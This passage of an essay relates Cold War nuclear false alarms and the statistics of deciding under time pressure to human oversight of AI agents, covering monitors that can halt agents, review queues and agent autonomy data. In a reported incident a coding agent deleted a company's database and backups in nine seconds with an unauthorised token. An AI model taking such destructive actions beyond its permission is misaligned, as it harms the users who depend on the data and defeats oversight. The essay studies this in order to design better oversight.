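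*SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo to Brzezinski dated 3 October 1979, records a similar call, though this one went to Odom. He joined a warning conference at four that morning, after one of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land in the sea off Oregon. Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered a wider call that would have included Brzezinski, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

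Brzezinski may have merged this episode with the later alarms when retelling it, though that is a guess. The story is too poorly supported to be evidence that an American president was once a minute away from having to decide, although the lack of a written note does not prove that nobody called Brzezinski.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 26 September 1983, a newly installed Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a few missiles. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds triggered a false alarm from the satellites. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge that night, later said he had broken protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow because nobody starts a war with only five missiles.

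Petrov judged the alarm by what an attacker would plausibly do. This is a weaker check than a radar that detects no missiles, because it depends on guessing the enemy's plans correctly. At the time, Soviet leaders had some reason to fear a small, fast strike. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, the Soviet system could give 15 to 30 minutes' warning, but the Pershing II missiles the United States was about to deploy in Europe could hit protected targets in the western Soviet Union in about eight minutes. Petrov was right about the alarm, but the same reasoning could have failed against an attack that began with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

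On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a large research rocket rising off the coast of Norway and thought it might be the start of an American attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently did not reach the crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the launch had prompted him to activate Russia's mobile nuclear command system. If so, this alarm, unlike the American ones, reached the person who could order a launch. By most accounts, the crews tracked the rocket until they could tell from its path that it was not heading for Russia.

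| Alarm | What the screens showed | Steps taken before it was resolved | What exposed the error | Review window left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 missiles | Fighters and the president's command plane took off | Satellites and radars had detected nothing | 1–3 minutes for submarine missiles, 19–21 for land-based ones |
| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles | Bomber crews started engines | Silent sensors, illogical numbers, different screens | Most of it when officers first doubted the data, none by the formal end |
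| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 missiles | Bomber crews started engines | Silent sensors and a known fault | Most of it |
| 26 September 1983 | Five missiles | None reported | Petrov thought the attack too small | Unknown, out of 15–30 minutes |
| 25 January 1995 | One rocket resembling an American missile | Yeltsin activated the command system | The rocket's path, by most accounts | Unknown |

In the American cases, officers caught the error by consulting data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. The same check is useful for AI systems. If the online shop's dashboard reports that the refund assistant has just paid out 200 suspicious refunds, the supervisor can look at the bank's own record of payments, which a fault in the dashboard would not affect. A second dashboard that draws on the same log would repeat any error in that log. Independent evidence can be harder to find for an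 AI system than for a missile, because a missile gives off heat and reflects radar whatever its owner wants, while the only record of what an AI agent did may be one that the agent wrote.

### Why the bombers moved before anyone believed the warning

In June 1980, SAC ordered its crews to start their engines in under two minutes, although NORAD had already said it saw nothing. Brown explained that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. A missile launch still had to wait for the later conferences and the president's order. The rules differed because bombers need every available minute to escape an attack on their base, and crews can switch the engines off again if the warning is false. Hart and Goldwater therefore called the order prudent.

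The November 1979 alarm broadly fits this pattern of mild precautions on weak evidence and strict checks before a launch. Fighters and a command plane took off while, by Brown's account, the nuclear forces did nothing. The other two cases fit less well. In 1983, Petrov held back the warning before anyone else could take precautions. In 1995, Yeltsin's reported first step was to prepare the equipment for ordering a launch, which did not protect any forces from attack. The pattern therefore describes American procedures over a few months, when SAC had bombers to protect and written rules for doing so, and does not show that people under pressure naturally take the mildest step first.

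The precautions also had drawbacks. On 3 June, the commander of American forces in the Pacific launched an airborne command post because the threat assessment conference had convened. The plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert and raise their own in response. An official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Bomber crews can switch off their engines, but that can't undo whatever a rival has already concluded from the alert.

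American commanders evidently came to think SAC had been reacting too easily. According to Budura, the new rule required SAC to wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors supplied direct evidence. Waiting reduces false starts but gives the bombers less time to escape a real attack.

### How close did these alarms come to war?

Brown concluded from the November alarm that the system corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come anywhere near starting a nuclear war in June 1980. But GAO thought the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and Kimball attributes the world's survival of the Cold War to luck. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, warned in a memo (State Department, 1979) that false alerts were "not a rare" event and that officials had become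 complacent about them.

Brown and the senators have the better case that the United States did not come close to launching its missiles. Officers had strong evidence within minutes that the warnings were false, and none of the alarms led to a missile attack conference. This is evidence that officers below the president filtered out bad warnings.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that this success depended on circumstances. If Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm, or if the superpowers had been in an acute crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada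 and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, the sensors would have been detecting real launches, and officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the false numbers.

The record on preventing faults is also much worse than on catching them. Test data was mistaken for a real attack again after Brown had ruled out a recurrence, and the chip's errors recurred despite a program written to stop them. In July 1980 Brown told Carter that tests could not make the suspect circuit fail again, and that an unrelated malfunction might cause another alert. Each repeated fault gave the officers another chance to make a mistake.

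### What surviving cases cannot show

The alarms that people caught are too few to show that human judgement is reliable. NORAD's count for 1977 to 1983 includes only six threat assessment conferences. If each alarm of this kind independently has a chance p of ending in a mistaken launch, the chance of getting through six of them safely is (1 − p)⁶. That is 53 per cent if p is 10 per cent and 12 per cent if p is 30 per cent, so a country with dangerously poor judgement could have had the same record.

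A larger sample would not entirely solve the problem, because of survivorship bias. People can study these alarms only because none of them led to nuclear war. If one had, there might be no historians to record it, or no archives for them to use. If every failure destroyed the record, the surviving record would contain only successes whether p was 1 per cent or 50 per cent, so it would give no information about p.

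No missile attack conference took place in these years. If one had taken place and ended peacefully, its participants would have left notes, so the absence of such conferences is some evidence of how well the earlier steps worked. But it also means that no American president had to judge a false warning under the formal procedure. The American cases therefore cannot show how well a president would do it, and Yeltsin's case is a single example with little detail.

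There is also a bias in the other direction, because writers choose the most frightening cases and the great majority of warnings were dull. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski that officers had taken seven minutes to trace an alarm that June to a computer error at one radar. An attack had looked unlikely from the start, because that radar was one of the last in the warning sequence and would not normally have been the only one to report it. Secrecy makes the overall balance hard to judge. For example, the public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 for more than thirty years.

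Overseers of most AI systems can avoid the survivorship problem because their mistakes stay on record. The shop can also send its supervisor fake warnings about the refund assistant and count how many the supervisor judges correctly. Such drills are possible even for an AI system whose failure could be catastrophic, but participants may know that nothing terrible will happen if they are wrong.

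## How less time makes both kinds of error more likely

A person who receives a warning can err by acting on a false alarm or by failing to act on a real danger. Good evidence makes both errors less likely, but it takes time to arrive, so a reviewer with less time has to accept more false alarms, more misses or both. Statistical theory shows how large this effect can be. Researchers have used similar reasoning to estimate how often a false missile warning might start a nuclear war.

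### When a warning justifies action

A reviewer who wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible should follow this rule:

act if evidence ratio > (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × odds against a real danger

The evidence ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not. For example, if a certain radar track appears in 80 per cent of real attacks and 2 per cent of harmless events, the ratio is 40. The odds are the reviewer's odds before seeing the evidence, and the harm of a false alarm means the harm done by acting on it. If the odds against an attack are 100 to 1 and both errors are equally harmful, the ratio must exceed 100 to justify action, so 40 is too low. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10 and the reviewer should act.

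Much of the dispute over launch on warning is about how much harm each kind of error would do. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. If American forces could still retaliate after riding out a real attack, as Montoya and Kemp argue, a miss would do little extra harm and the president should demand overwhelming evidence before launching. If they could not, weaker evidence would be enough. A paper from the Hudson Institute recommends missile defences and command links that can survive an attack, so that riding it out becomes a credible option. Under the rule, these measures make a miss less harmful, so the president can wait for stronger evidence.

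American forces already use different thresholds for different threats. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes two standards in a 2011 Strategic Command document. Short-range missiles in a regional war leave commanders little time, so their warning system reports as fast as it can, even though this means more false reports. Warnings of an attack on North America have to be unambiguous. This difference fits the rule, because troops who take cover for nothing lose a few minutes, while a false report to the president could contribute to a nuclear war. According to the document, no setting of the system can eliminate false reports.

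### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose that one signal in 10,000 comes from a real danger, and that a test detects 95 per cent of real dangers and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless signals. Among 10,000 signals, the test will probably detect the one real danger but will also raise about ten false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are right.

This is the base-rate effect, and it can occur even with a good test. The alarm is strong evidence, with an evidence ratio of 950 (95 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent). But the odds against a real danger started at 9,999 to 1, and the alarm lowers them only to about 10.5 to 1. Acting on the alarm alone makes sense if a miss would be more than about 10.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

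A test that produces many false alarms can also cause misses, and hospitals have this problem with patient monitors. PSNet, a patient safety website, summarises a study of every monitor alarm in five intensive care units, which found that the vast majority were false. Staff who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore the monitors, and a real alarm can then go unanswered.

A second test greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the reviewer acts only when two equally good tests both raise the alarm, false alarms fall to one in a million harmless signals, and about 99 per cent of the double alarms indicate real dangers. But the reviewer now misses almost 10 per cent of real dangers instead of 5 per cent, and has to wait for the second result.

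### What a shorter window does to the errors

A simple model shows the effect of time. Imagine that the reviewer keeps a running score. Each minute, a real danger adds one point on average and a harmless event adds none, while random noise moves the score up or down by about a point. After T minutes, the average scores for real and harmless events differ by T points. The noise has grown only to √T points, because its ups and downs partly cancel out. Dividing the difference by the noise gives the separation between the two cases:

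separation = k√T

Here k measures how informative each minute is. We invented the value used in this example, which is 1, and the model assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. The table includes Marsh's estimates of 22 minutes for land-based missiles and 4 minutes for submarine-launched ones.

| Review window | Separation | Misses, with false alarms fixed at 0.1% | False alarms, with misses fixed at 5% | Each error, if both are equal |
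|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 4.7 | 5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 16 minutes | 4.0 | 18% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 9 minutes | 3.0 | 54% | 9% | 7% |
| 4 minutes | 2.0 | 86% | 36% | 16% |

Raising the threshold score reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Marsh described this trade-off for missile warnings and concluded that a policy can at best balance the two errors. With less time, every available balance is worse. A reviewer with 22 minutes can keep both error rates at about 1 per cent, but with four minutes the lowest rate at which the two can be equal is 16 per cent.

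These figures are worse still when real dangers are rare. If one signal in 10,000 is real, about one alarm in 12 is correct after 22 minutes. After four minutes, a reviewer who keeps false alarms at 0.1 per cent misses most real dangers, and about one alarm in 70 is correct. If the reviewer instead keeps misses at 5 per cent, only about one alarm in 3,800 is correct.

When time is short, the reviewer's prior beliefs also carry more weight. In this model, 22 minutes of evidence about a real danger typically produces an evidence ratio of about 60,000, enough to overcome odds of 10,000 to 1 against. Four minutes typically produces a ratio of about 7, which would hardly change the mind of someone who started with those odds. Petrov's judgment, for example, rested on his prior belief that nobody starts a war with five missiles. In a severe crisis, an officer who already expected an attack could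 reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

Poor evidence can also make a danger look smaller than it is. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) describes this problem in predicting satellite collisions. When analysts know less about where two objects are, their calculations spread the probability over a larger region, so less of it falls on the small region where the objects would collide. The calculated risk can therefore fall because the data got worse. A reviewer with time for only a few rough measurements could be reassured in the same way and miss a real danger.

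The square-root formula assumes that evidence arrives steadily, but evidence about missiles arrives in bursts, first from satellites and minutes later from radars. Extra time helps only if new evidence arrives during it. Better evidence can compensate for a shorter window. In November 1979, officers needed only a minute to spot the error because they could check the sensors directly. In the model, doubling k has the same effect as making the window four times as long.

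### Wald's sequential test

The formal theory of when to stop gathering evidence comes from Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on quality control for American war production during the Second World War. In Wald's sequential test, the reviewer updates the evidence ratio whenever new evidence arrives. If the ratio rises above an upper limit, the reviewer acts, and if it falls below a lower limit, the reviewer dismisses the warning. Between the limits, the reviewer keeps waiting. The limits depend on the errors that the reviewer will accept:

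upper limit = (1 − miss rate) ÷ false alarm rate

lower limit = miss rate ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

The limits are 950 and about 0.05 when the miss rate is 5 per cent and the false alarm rate is 0.1 per cent. With these limits, the test applied to the running score with k = 1 takes an average of 13 minutes to reach a decision when the danger is real and six minutes when the event is harmless. A reviewer who always waited for a fixed time would need about 22 minutes for the same error rates. Wald and his colleague Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs less evidence on average.

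This speed depends on being able to continue the test when the evidence is unclear, which a deadline prevents. By 22 minutes, the test would have confirmed more than 80 per cent of real dangers and dismissed about 98 per cent of harmless events. By four minutes, it would have confirmed only about 1 per cent of real dangers and dismissed 43 per cent of harmless events. If the reviewer had to choose then, nearly every real danger would still be unresolved.

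### Two models of mistaken nuclear war

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used a mathematical model of the warning sequence and NORAD's data on false alarms to study what would happen if a false alarm lasted longer than the time available to resolve it. They concluded that leaders in a severe crisis would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, and that both superpowers seemed to expect to do so. They estimated that, under that policy, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack.

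NORAD's records list 255 missile display conferences in 1983, or about 21 every 30 days. By a rough calculation, if one conference in 30 lasted past the deadline, the chance of at least one such failure in a 30-day crisis at that rate would be about 50 per cent.

Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, two of the three researchers. The model counted every display conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, and it assumed that retaliation would follow automatically when time ran out. Marsh replied that people make the decision at every stage. The number of conferences rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, but new sensors, more Soviet missile tests and revised rules for calling conferences could explain the increase.

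The objection to assuming automatic retaliation is strong, because nobody launched during the 32-minute alarm of 3 June 1980, even though it lasted longer than a land-based missile's flight. But officers already doubted that warning, and there was no acute crisis that night. The 50 per cent estimate is therefore better read as the chance that leaders in a long crisis would face an unresolved alarm, not the chance that they would start a war.

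Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, added the missing steps. Their model treats false alarms as a Poisson process, in which alarms arrive independently at a constant average rate. In calm periods, a false alarm has to reach a threat assessment conference before it can lead to a launch. In a crisis, a display conference that officers fail to resolve in time can also do so. The model calculates the chance of that failure as:

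chance that an alarm stays unresolved = e^(−w/y)

Here w is the time available, y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm, and e is about 2.718. The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) takes most of its timings from Wallace and colleagues. The average resolution time is between one and six minutes, with 3.5 as the most likely value. For the United States under launch on warning, the most likely decision time is 20.25 minutes for an attack by land-based missiles and 3.25 minutes for one by submarine missiles. With these values, the formula gives about 0.3 per cent of alarms unresolved in the land-based case and 40 per cent in the submarine case. Russian leaders facing a submarine attack have effectively no time in the model, so almost every such alarm would stay unresolved.

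The other main inputs are as follows.

- Display conferences occur at one of the seven yearly rates recorded from 1977 to 1983, between 43 and 255.
- There are either no threat assessment conferences in a year or two, as in those records.
- The yearly chance of a crisis between the United States and Russia is between 0 and 6 per cent, most likely 2 per cent, and a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.
- If a false alarm reaches leaders during a crisis, the chance that they launch could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with every value equally likely.
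- In calm periods, the chance that they launch averages one in three. The researchers had one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which ended without a launch.

The researchers ran the model 10,000 times, drawing new input values each time. They also ran a version in which leaders never launch outside a crisis. The results below are yearly chances of a launch on a false warning. The last column shows the chances if both countries keep their missile submarines far enough away that submarine missiles take as long to arrive as land-based ones.

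| Assumption | Mean | Median | Middle 90% of results | Median with distant submarines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% | 0.3% |
| Leaders launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% | 0.03% |

The final column shows the effect of time alone, because moving the submarines changes neither the number of false alarms nor how quickly officers resolve them. The extra minutes cut the median risk by two-thirds in the first version and by nine-tenths in the second.

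The estimates of total risk deserve much less confidence. The highest value in the first range is 350 times the lowest, and the estimated chance that leaders launch is based on almost no evidence, because the model has one case for calm periods and none for crises. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to particular values than to ranges and trends. They checked the model against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when no such launch occurred. That record counts against a yearly risk above 8 per cent, but it is only weak evidence against lower values. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of 37 years without a launch would still be about 47 per cent.

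The model also assumes that Russian warning systems and procedures work much like American ones. Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, writes that there is virtually no documentary evidence on Soviet and Russian incidents, although semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews probably cover the most serious ones. There is therefore little basis for estimating how often Russian false alarms occur or how long officers take to resolve them.

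### How the slowest alarms change the result

Both the benefit of time and the total risk depend heavily on how many alarms take unusually long to resolve. Suppose a system produces 100 false alarms a year and people take an average of two minutes to resolve each one. If resolution times follow the exponential pattern in the formula above, about 13.5 alarms a year remain unresolved after four minutes, but only about one every 600 years remains unresolved after 22 minutes.

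Suppose the average is still two minutes but a few alarms last much longer, which statisticians call a heavier tail. For example, the fraction of alarms still unresolved after t minutes might be 1/(1 + t/2)². About 11 alarms a year would then outlast a four-minute window, slightly fewer than in the exponential case. But 0.7 a year would outlast 22 minutes, about 400 times as many as before. One system could therefore be far more dangerous than another with the same average response time.

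Barrett and colleagues say the exponential pattern is an assumption that needs checking against data. The alarm of 3 June 1980 gives a small reason to doubt it. If the 999 display conferences of 1977 to 1983 had followed that pattern with an average of 3.5 minutes, the chance of any lasting as long as 32 minutes would have been only about 10 per cent. One case can't settle the question, but overseers who want to know whether a review window is long enough should record the slowest cases as well as the average.

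### Shared causes and crises

Independence between alarms matters as much as time. Marsh estimated that one kind of sensor might give a false alarm, confirmed by its ground site, about once a year. Under launch on warning, one such alarm would be enough for a mistaken launch if the president chose to act on it. Under a policy of launch under attack, a mistaken launch would also require a second false alarm that overlapped with the first for at least three minutes. Marsh calculated that two independent false alarms would overlap for that long about once in 19,467 years.

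That difference shrinks sharply if one cause can fool both kinds of sensor. If just one false alarm in 1,000 has such a cause, the expected wait falls from over 19,000 years to about 950. The true share is unknown, and the expected wait depends almost entirely on it.

Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* describes two ways shared errors can arise. A fault can occur outside the sensors, as in 1980, when a faulty chip put false numbers in messages between command posts. Or a real event, such as the launch of a long-range missile with a conventional warhead, can look like an attack to both satellites and radars. Checking the sensors separately exposed the chip's error, but after such a launch it would only confirm the false impression.

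Errors can also arrive in clusters within a single system. Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, studied a hypothetical automatic system that warns of an attack when it counts 11 missile launches within five minutes. If it falsely detects 20.6 launches an hour, each independently, it gives two false warnings a year. If the same number of false detections arrive in pairs, because two sensors respond to one natural event and the system counts it twice, it gives 149 a year. If they arrive in threes, it gives more than 1,000.

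Turner also calculated how much confirmation would raise the chance of missing an attack and how much time it would take. The calculation uses three independent systems, each of which has a 95 per cent chance of detecting an attack and gives two false warnings a year.

| Systems that must agree | Chance of detecting an attack | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.99% | 6 a year |
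| Any two of three | 99.3% | 1 in 4,200 years |
| All three | 85.7% | 1 in 800 million years |

Requiring two systems to agree is the best compromise in this example. Requiring all three causes many more misses and delays the warning. If the systems' response times vary by up to five minutes, waiting for all three takes about 2.4 minutes longer on average than acting on the first, which is more than half of a four-minute window. Turner warned that clustered errors would make false confirmations more likely, perhaps much more, so the very long waits in the table are best read as a result of assuming that errors are perfectly independent.

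Crises can also change how officers interpret the same evidence. According to Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. If tension was already high, a false alarm from one kind of sensor could therefore be enough. NORAD even considered treating the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. Barrett and colleagues include the lower standard of evidence in their model, but not how fear, exhaustion or earlier alarms might affect a leader's judgement.

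Averages over many years can hide this danger. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the worst month of 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, probably accounted for more than 10 per cent of the total risk of nuclear war over 66 years. If the risk had been constant, each month would have accounted for about 0.13 per cent. A policy that looks acceptable on average could therefore fail when leaders most need it.

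The models may also underestimate the safeguards. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) credits very conservative engineering for the fact that no false alarm in nuclear command systems has led to a loss. A model that assigns leaders a random chance of launching largely leaves out the effect of that engineering. Good engineering can reduce faults and provide independent evidence, but it can't increase an enemy missile's flight time, which limits how long leaders have to decide.

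### A monitor that can halt an AI agent

The same calculations apply to software that watches an AI system and can stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI agent makes 10,000 changes a day to a hospital's computer network, and that one of them would cut a ward off from its patient records. A monitor checks each change, catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of the others. As in the earlier example, only about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct.

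Halting the agent for a few minutes costs $50, and a harmful change that goes through costs $5,000. The threshold rule requires an evidence ratio of about 100, and an alarm has a ratio of 950, so the hospital should let the monitor halt the agent. Ten false alarms a day cost about $500 and the remaining misses about $250, compared with $5,000 a day without the monitor. If a halt shut down part of the network and cost $1,000, the required ratio would rise to about 2,000, more than a single alarm provides, and the hospital should then require a second sign of trouble before a halt.

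Suppose that each second gives this monitor as much evidence as each minute gave the missile reviewer. If a change takes effect after 22 seconds, the best threshold for these costs keeps the daily loss to about $650. If the monitor has only four seconds, the daily loss is about $4,750 even with the best threshold, which is hardly better than having no monitor. A threshold that caught 95 per cent of harmful changes in four seconds would halt the agent about 3,600 times a day. That would cost about $180,000 and produce far more alarms than staff at most hospitals could review.

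The hospital could gain the time it needs by delaying every routine change for another 18 seconds. But the delay could cause harm if the agent is blocking an attack that spreads within seconds. For those changes, the hospital would need to get evidence faster or have a less disruptive way to halt the agent.

The hospital should also expect the error rates to change. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms are more common when a missile warning system is new, and the same may be true of an AI monitor. Attackers are a greater problem, because they can look for harmful changes that the monitor tends to miss. The monitor may therefore detect a much smaller share of attacks than of ordinary mistakes.

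A second monitor is useful only if it makes different mistakes. With two independent monitors, about 99 per cent of double alarms would be right. If both relied on the same AI model, and the second therefore repeated one in ten of the first's false alarms, the hospital would get about one false double alarm a day, and fewer than half of its double alarms would be right.

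## How fast AI systems act and how much people can review

The four-second window in the hospital example is imaginary, but in April 2026 a real AI agent deleted a company's main database in nine seconds. Most actions by AI agents are harmless or easy to reverse, so speed alone does not determine whether people can oversee them. The time a reviewer has for each case also depends on how many cases arrive at once, even when none has a deadline.

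### How long coding agents run between interventions

The best measurements come from coding agents, which write, run and repair software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, including those through its coding agent, Claude Code. The researchers timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. This threshold then fell a little, perhaps because many new users joined.

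A typical user therefore gets the agent's work in under a minute, but may not have checked the steps. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

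That reading is plausible, but users also interrupt for reasons other than safety. They most often did so to correct the agent or give it missing technical details (32 per cent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Neither figure measures how often users stopped a harmful action in time. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So people may intervene less because there is less to correct.

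Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by its customers' agents, such as running a command or sending a message. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where approving every step takes too long. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions looked irreversible. These are rough estimates, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not tell whether some were simulations or whether the customer's staff reviewed them later. The estimates also cover only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

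### Nine seconds to delete a database

The database belonged to PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, Crane said the agent deleted the database and its backups with a single command to the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

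The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the agent encountered mismatched login details and tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token that the company had not realised would allow this, so it was able to delete the data without being authorised to. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. The Verge also warns that some details come from the chatbot's account, which is weak evidence.

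Crane would have had nine seconds to notice the deletion, understand it and stop it. Even a very fast reviewer might have been too late, because a single command did the damage and left no later step to block. A useful review had to come before that command. One incident can't show how often agents do this, but it does show that an agent's usual pace is a poor guide to how fast it can do serious damage.

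### How fast intruders spread through a network

People who defend computer networks face a similar range of speeds. They measure breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and the intruder's move to other machines. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminals took 29 minutes on average in 2025 and the fastest took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the average was 65 per cent faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. One intruder began stealing data within four minutes.

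These figures cover intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, and the company sells protection against them. They also don't separate the effect of AI from that of better criminal techniques. But the gap between the average and the fastest case matters for anyone planning a review, because a defender can phone a colleague and look at the evidence in 29 minutes but can't do either in 27 seconds.

*SoK*, a review of AI in essential services (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), proposes using the time between detecting a problem and containing it as one test of whether a system is safe to use. It also describes a hypothetical electricity company whose AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action because an attacker has tampered with the documents it relies on. A tired operator under time pressure might accept the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure, and the company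 would then lose control of the outcome even though a person approves each action.

### A hundred years of agent work in four days

Large teams of agents create a different problem, because they can produce far more work than anyone could read. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work by one agent running day and night. A person who could read an hour of an agent's work in one minute would need more than seven working years to finish.

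Nobody had to do that to trust the result, since a computer can check a finished proof however the agents found it. But the check covers only the proof, so it would not reveal whether one of the agents had used somebody else's password while looking for it. Most work also lacks a complete automatic check. For example, no program could prove that the online shop's assistant had paid 10,000 refunds only to customers who deserved them.

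### How volume shortens the time for each case

Suppose that one reviewer clears an average of 20 cases an hour, spending about three minutes on each. If 16 cases arrive in an average hour, the reviewer can keep up, but a case still waits an average of 12 minutes because some cases arrive close together. If 19 arrive, the average wait is 57 minutes. The formula is:

average wait in hours = a ÷ (c × (c − a))

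Here a is the number of cases that arrive per hour and c is the number the reviewer can clear per hour. Going from 16 arrivals to 19 adds less than a fifth to the work but cuts the spare capacity, c − a, from four cases an hour to one. The last column of the table shows what happens if each case also has a deadline, as when a payment goes out after 30 minutes unless the reviewer stops it.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before review | Cases still unreviewed or under review after 30 minutes |
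|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 0.7% |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes | 14% |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 37% |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 61% |

At 20 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing and there is no stable average wait. The formula assumes a single reviewer who takes cases in order and never tires, cases that arrive independently at random, and review times that vary in the exponential pattern described earlier. It also assumes that no case leaves the queue unreviewed and that the queue runs long enough for the average to settle. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average waits would be half as long as the formula gives. If cases arrived in bursts, as they might when one fault affects many agents at once, the waits would be longer than the formula gives.

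Adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the average wait at 19 arrivals an hour from 57 minutes to less than one. It costs less to have one reviewer work faster. If arrivals double from 16 to 32 an hour, a lone reviewer can keep the average wait at 12 minutes by spending about 100 seconds on each case instead of 180, but every case then gets much less thought.

AI agents can easily produce this kind of increase. An agent that took 45 seconds per turn and always had a new task ready would return work 80 times an hour, four times as fast as this reviewer can review it. One option is to review only the riskiest actions. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a reviewer who receives 16 cases an hour could cover the irreversible ones among 2,000 actions an hour. This works only if the company can tell in advance which actions are irreversible, and PocketOS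 did not know that its token allowed the deletion.

Time that a warning spends in a queue adds to the communication step of the time budget, because the warning has not yet reached the person who must judge it. The nuclear record is of little help in understanding such queues, because even in 1983, the busiest year in NORAD's figures, officers held fewer than one missile display conference a day about a possible threat.

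### AI-supported targeting in the war on Iran

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system also helped choose the weapons. Anthropic's Claude was part of the system.

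*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (Washington Institute, 2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

Many people can work at once and planners can choose targets before a war starts, so these averages do not show how long anyone spent on a target. They are more useful for estimating how much labour a given standard of review would take. If a careful check took one team two hours, 1,000 targets would need about 83 teams working for 24 hours. If each check took ten minutes, seven teams would be enough. Nobody outside the military can say which case is closer to the truth without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and how far ahead.

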